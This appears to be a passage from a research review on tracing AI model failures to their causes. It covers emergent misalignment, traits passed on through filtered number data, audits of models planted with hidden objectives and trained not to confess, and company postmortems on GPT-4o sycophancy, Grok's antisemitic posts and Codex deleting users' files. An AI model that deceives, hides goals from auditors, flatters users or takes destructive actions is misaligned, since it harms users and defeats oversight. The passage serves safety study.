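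Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a larger comparison, with eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning data sets. They counted eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. If the original model shows behaviour $b$ at a rate $r_b$ and the fine-tuned model at a rate $r'_b$, the shift is

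$$\Delta_b=\frac{r'_b-r_b}{1-r_b}.$$

The shift is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, so a rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5, and a rise from 0% to 20% is a shift of 0.2. For 12 of the data sets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these shifted very little overall.

Models trained on insecure code and models trained on wrong mathematics both scored zero on average on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. Yet the insecure-code models shifted by 0.18 in discrimination, and the wrong-mathematics models shifted by 0.31 in deception. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the same model was tested on different samples of questions.

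So the profiles contain information that the single rate loses, but that information may not be about the training data. The two models in a pair could differ in their starting model as well as their data. The starting model mattered a great deal, with average shifts ranging from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The largest shift was in deception for nine of the 13 data sets, which makes their profiles harder to tell apart. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so it is unknown how much two models trained on the same data would differ. Kucab and colleagues could check whether cell colonies given the same treatment had similar profiles. The equivalent here would be to train several copies on each data set and see whether a new copy's profile is enough to identify its data set.

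Two other studies suggest that the pattern partly predates the fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features that control the misalignment and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They found many stories about villains and domination. If a model learns to imitate villains in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice only makes the imitation more likely, both data sets are causes. Testing the role of the pretraining data would require pretraining a model without the stories, which takes far more computing power than repeating the fine-tuning.

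### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Anyone who read the fine-tuning data in these experiments would notice the flawed code or bad advice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that data with no visible sign of a behaviour can still pass it on to a model. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. After discarding every response that contained anything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

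Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by training GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. Students of teachers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested, did so less than 1% of the time. In another test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed every wrong answer and anything a judge model flagged as suspicious, which was 56% of the solutions. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

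Betley and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on nearly 15,000 number sequences that a copy of GPT-4o had written under instructions to be evil. The sequences often included 666 and 911, which seemed the obvious cause, but Cloud and colleagues' results with filtered data suggest that patterns people can't recognize may also have contributed.

Two results make it unlikely that the filters missed subtle references to owls. Showing a model the same numbers in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect. Students also usually acquired the trait only if they had the same base model as the teacher, whereas a meaningful reference should work on any model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but they reportedly began from the same weights.

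Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives that describes how the model's outputs on the student's training prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

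$$\Delta_S=\epsilon J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta_T,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta_T^{\mathsf T}\Delta_S=\epsilon\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

For example, if $\Delta_T=(1,2)$ and $J=(3,1)$, then $J\Delta_T=5$ and the student moves in the direction $(15,5)$. The dot product of this direction with the teacher's step is $5^2=25$. Because this dot product is always a square, it can't be negative, so imitation never moves the student against the teacher's step, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

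The theorem covers only one small training step, but fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that was only instructed to love owls, though Cloud and colleagues repeated that experiment with fine-tuned teachers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a popular training shortcut that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, a love of cats spread best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins didn't spread at all. When the researchers trained all the model's weights, the effect disappeared.

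The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when training and testing used the same standard prompt. When the test had no system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues studied open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so their explanation may not apply to GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, which is hard to explain by LoRA alone. The size of the risk in ordinary training is therefore uncertain, but the original experiments show that harmless-looking data can be the training cause of a model's behavior.

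TURF would help little with such a cause, because it would describe the training examples only as lists of numbers. Influence functions might do better, since they don't depend on what the text means. Records of which model wrote each data set would also help, because a failure that has spread this way most likely came from data sets written by models with the same starting weights as the failing model.

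### Searching for a hidden objective

The researchers in all these experiments knew what they had planted, whereas an auditing game tests whether people who don't know can find it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different levels of access investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the biases of its reward model, the program that scores responses during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Later studies have mostly replaced the teams with AI agents.

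Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave agents information from inside the model. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1n\sum_x\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right).$$

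$h_j(x)$ is the activity at token $j$ of text $x$, and $n$ is the number of texts. Differences that vary from text to text tend to cancel in the average, while a bias present in every text remains. The researchers translated this average into related words and added a multiple of it to the model's activity while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation produced words such as "Culinary", and the addition produced text that resembled a baking manual.

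An agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified at least the general subject of the training in 91% of 33 cases. An agent without the results did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The agent identified this preference from the traces alone, although a human reading the training data would have seen only numbers. Only one model of this kind was tested.

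The main objection, which Minder and colleagues raise themselves, is that these models may be unrealistically easy cases. When every training document concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring text about baking, even where the subject is irrelevant. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text removed most of the trace, and the agents' average score no longer rose above 2 out of 5. In some models the mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so part of the trace may have faded because the training worked less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Developers normally combine many data sets in post-training, so a single faulty one would probably be much harder to detect.

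### Audits of many planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a harder test from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or excessive deference to users, and trained models to show each one using either example conversations or documents about the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses each time. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

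| Access | Tool | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Chat | Results of an automated test for misbehaviour | 30.9% |
| Raw input | Continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Raw input | Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Raw input | Finishing a response that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Internal activity | Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three raw-input rows, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same methods did no better than conversation. The honesty tool did worst because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Other tools that used internal activity did better, and the best reached 44% (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Introspection Adapters*).

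A correct guess identifies the behaviour but not the data that caused it. The investigator came closer to attribution with some models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. It rarely noticed this behaviour through conversation, but when it had the models write the user's next message, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in their training data had. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

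Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Tools that use internal activity raised success for the first group and slightly lowered it for the second. Dilution may be one reason, since half of the example conversations were ordinary ones without the behaviour, and the same proportion of unrelated text nearly erased the traces in Minder and colleagues' models.

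An audit can also fail because there is little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The 13 models were apparently the benchmark's smaller Qwen versions, so the result may not apply to its Llama models. Those all showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

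Some types of failure are also easier to detect than others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for planted biases in medical models and found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its own words, the easier it was to catch through conversation.

Shenoy and colleagues started from known causes, as Goossens and colleagues did with repair genes. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on can be attached to other models built from the same original. With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for having the model continue plain text, so the lead may be very small.

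They also tried the add-on on a copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, rebuilt from Llama 3.3 70B. The copy had 52 habits, all of which served to score well with a biased reward model. Its answers disclosed two of them without the add-on and 16 with it, but never disclosed the aim of scoring well with the reward model. The add-on was trained on models that were each labelled with one behaviour, which may be why the answers included habits but not the objective behind them. An auditor with that list would still have to work out that the 16 habits had a common cause.

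## Developers' reports on failures in deployed models

An outside auditor has to infer a model's history from its behaviour, but the company's own engineers can also look up what they changed and when. A few companies have published what they found after failures in their products. Some traced the failure to training. In other cases the model's weights hadn't changed, and the fault was in the software that runs the model or in the instructions the company gives it.

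### Flattery from GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users noticed that the model had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Outsiders at first suspected the system prompt, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change there that "may have caused this". OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called that explanation "relatively thin".

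OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT remembers users, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

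OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that OpenAI suspects caused the problem.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which it describes as more balanced. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't identify which change was responsible. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, and a rollback compares only the version with all three and the version with none. OpenAI reports no retraining with one change left out, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the thumbs-up reward played a role. The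 prompt change doesn't identify the cause either, because a new instruction can suppress a habit that came from training.

### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI had much better evidence for a stranger habit, which it described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

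The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the others did.

The Nerdy system prompt's request for playful language might have fully explained the model's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures, but OpenAI also looked at training because the habit had grown from one model to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have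 favoured their style rather than the words themselves, but either way it would have taught the model to use the words.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it, and that reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning data may have reinforced it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. The investigators also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

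OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's use of the words fell. The drop confirms that the setting produced many of the goblins, but it is little evidence about the reward, because removing a prompt doesn't retrain the model. By GPT-5.5, the habit was clearly in the trained model. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting after release. An analyst who saw only GPT-5.5's answers would have had no reason to suspect a personality that the model didn't offer.

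OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning creatures in Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction became public before the explanation did because OpenAI publishes Codex's code. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Its account gives no results for a model trained this way. Even if such a model stopped mentioning goblins, the filter alone might explain the change, so a proper test of the reward would change only the reward.

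Researchers outside OpenAI can imitate part of this process. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, answer 10,000 prompts from Tülu 3's data under a similar nerdy system prompt, and kept the answers that mentioned goblins as training data. Because the system prompt required a goblin in every answer, the data can help show how such a habit spreads, but not how OpenAI's reward created it.

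### Faults in the servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's report, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. In it, the company denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand.

| Fault | Models affected | Effect | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
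| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | 5 August | New routing from 4 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | Rollback by 2 September |
| Compiler bug in the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | 25–26 August | Rollbacks from 4 September |

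The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, affecting 16% of requests in the worst hour. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had constant trouble while others had none. Anthropic says the mixture of reports "didn't point to any single cause". Its usual tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations.

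The evidence for the compiler bug is the most direct. Engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on Google's AI chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They could not reproduce the error in Sonnet 4, so its effect on that model is uncertain, but they rolled the change back there as a precaution. Anthropic gives the share of requests affected by the routing fault, but for the wrong setting it gives only the dates and the models affected. It reports no failure rates from before and after either fix.

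The compiler bug also shows that a rollback can identify the change that exposed a fault without identifying the fault itself. The bug was older than the August update, but a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Undoing the update stopped the errors but did not fix the compiler.

The stray Thai characters didn't appear when customers used the same models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, which is strong evidence that the weights didn't cause them. Someone who considered only training causes might have blamed multilingual training data. Refitting programs make the same mistake when a process's signature is missing from the catalogue and they assign its mutations to the signatures that are there.

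A different software fault soon produced nearly the same failure at another company. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that some of Codex's answers switched languages mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. OpenAI's engineers traced this to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and estimated that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

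In principle, factorisation could have helped to separate Anthropic's three faults, because they did not always occur together. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.1 had only the wrong setting, Haiku 3.5 had only the compiler bug, and Sonnet 4 had only the routing fault until 25 August. A table of symptoms by model and day would therefore have included samples in which only one fault added to the model's ordinary errors, and such samples help to make a solution unique. The wrong setting also had distinctive symptoms, but the other two faults mostly made answers generally worse, so their signatures would probably have been flat and hard to tell apart. Even a perfect separation would have given engineers only the dates and models affected by each fault, which they would then have had to compare with their record of changes.

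### Instructions and settings

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) pointed to a recent line in Grok's published instructions that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and thought Grok's training had probably contributed too. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users.

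Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July accidentally brought back some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to copy the hate speech in some threads.

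Copying is a weaker explanation for the offensive posts that, as Engadget notes, appeared without any prompting. xAI also published no results from its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line mattered. The fix does not show this either, because xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the rest of the system at the same time.

Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be right, because the instructions may have triggered behaviour that the model had learned in pretraining. Giving the same three lines to other companies' models would help to show how much of the behaviour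 depended on Grok's training.

Anthropic's second investigation followed complaints in March and April 2026 from users of its coding tool, Claude Code, that the model had become less intelligent and more forgetful. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the model's default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

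Weeks of testing before release had found no harm from the word limits. After the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed all three changes on different dates in April. Customers who used the models directly rather than through Claude Code had not been affected, which again makes a training cause unlikely.

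Some failures require both a mistake by the model and a permissive setting. In July 2026, some Codex users found that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers without the usual protections. He said the model would try to redefine `$HOME`, which normally points to the user's personal folder, so that it pointed to a temporary one, and would then delete the personal folder by mistake. Different training might prevent the mistake and the protections might prevent the damage, so a change in either would affect the number of deleted files.

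### Why rollbacks favour some explanations

User complaints started most of these investigations but rarely identified the cause. Engineers found it by comparing versions, settings and servers, and by checking when each change had gone live. OpenAI came closest to attributing a failure from its pattern in the goblin case, but it still needed its records of rewards and training answers to get from a personality setting to a training cause.

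Engineers can undo a change to a server or a prompt within hours, often without touching anything else. Changes to training are harder to separate because they all end up in one set of weights, and restoring an older model removes them together. Companies can therefore confirm a serving or prompt fault much more easily than a faulty reward. Published cases will tend to have stronger evidence for causes outside training, even if those causes are no more common.

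A rollback is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the same week may affect the result. A staged release can avoid this if the company gives the new version to a random sample of users and compares their failures with everyone else's, but the company has to measure the right failure. OpenAI ran such a trial of the flattering GPT-4o, and the update did better on the measures it used.

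### What outsiders can check

These are a handful of cases, and the companies chose which to explain and what evidence to release. A company may be more willing to describe a fault it has already fixed than one it can't find or can't afford to remove. It may also prefer to blame a bug rather than its choice of training data. Outsiders can sometimes check part of a company's account. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts after an earlier incident in May 2025. But the lines that xAI blamed in July came from a separate piece of code, so a published prompt may not include every instruction a model receives.

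In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex had got worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September. Tibo reports that a team of OpenAI engineers spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. Tests had found slightly worse results on older machines, and statistical models relating user retention to the model, software version, hardware and other recorded details gave this some support. The team removed those machines. They also found that performance fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and they ruled out recent prompt changes and web search as causes. They found no single large cause and concluded that several smaller problems had combined with changes in how people used the product.

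OpenAI's engineers had missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes how a security measure in releases from 1 October removed settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical libraries. The programs still ran, but slowly, and one of his test calculations took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. He reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day and thanked him in its release notes. The fault can't explain complaints from September, because it didn't exist yet, but it may have added to later ones. The engineers had compared every version from 0.40 onwards without finding a regression, although the fault arrived in version 0.43. It affected only certain computer set-ups, which their tests probably didn't include.
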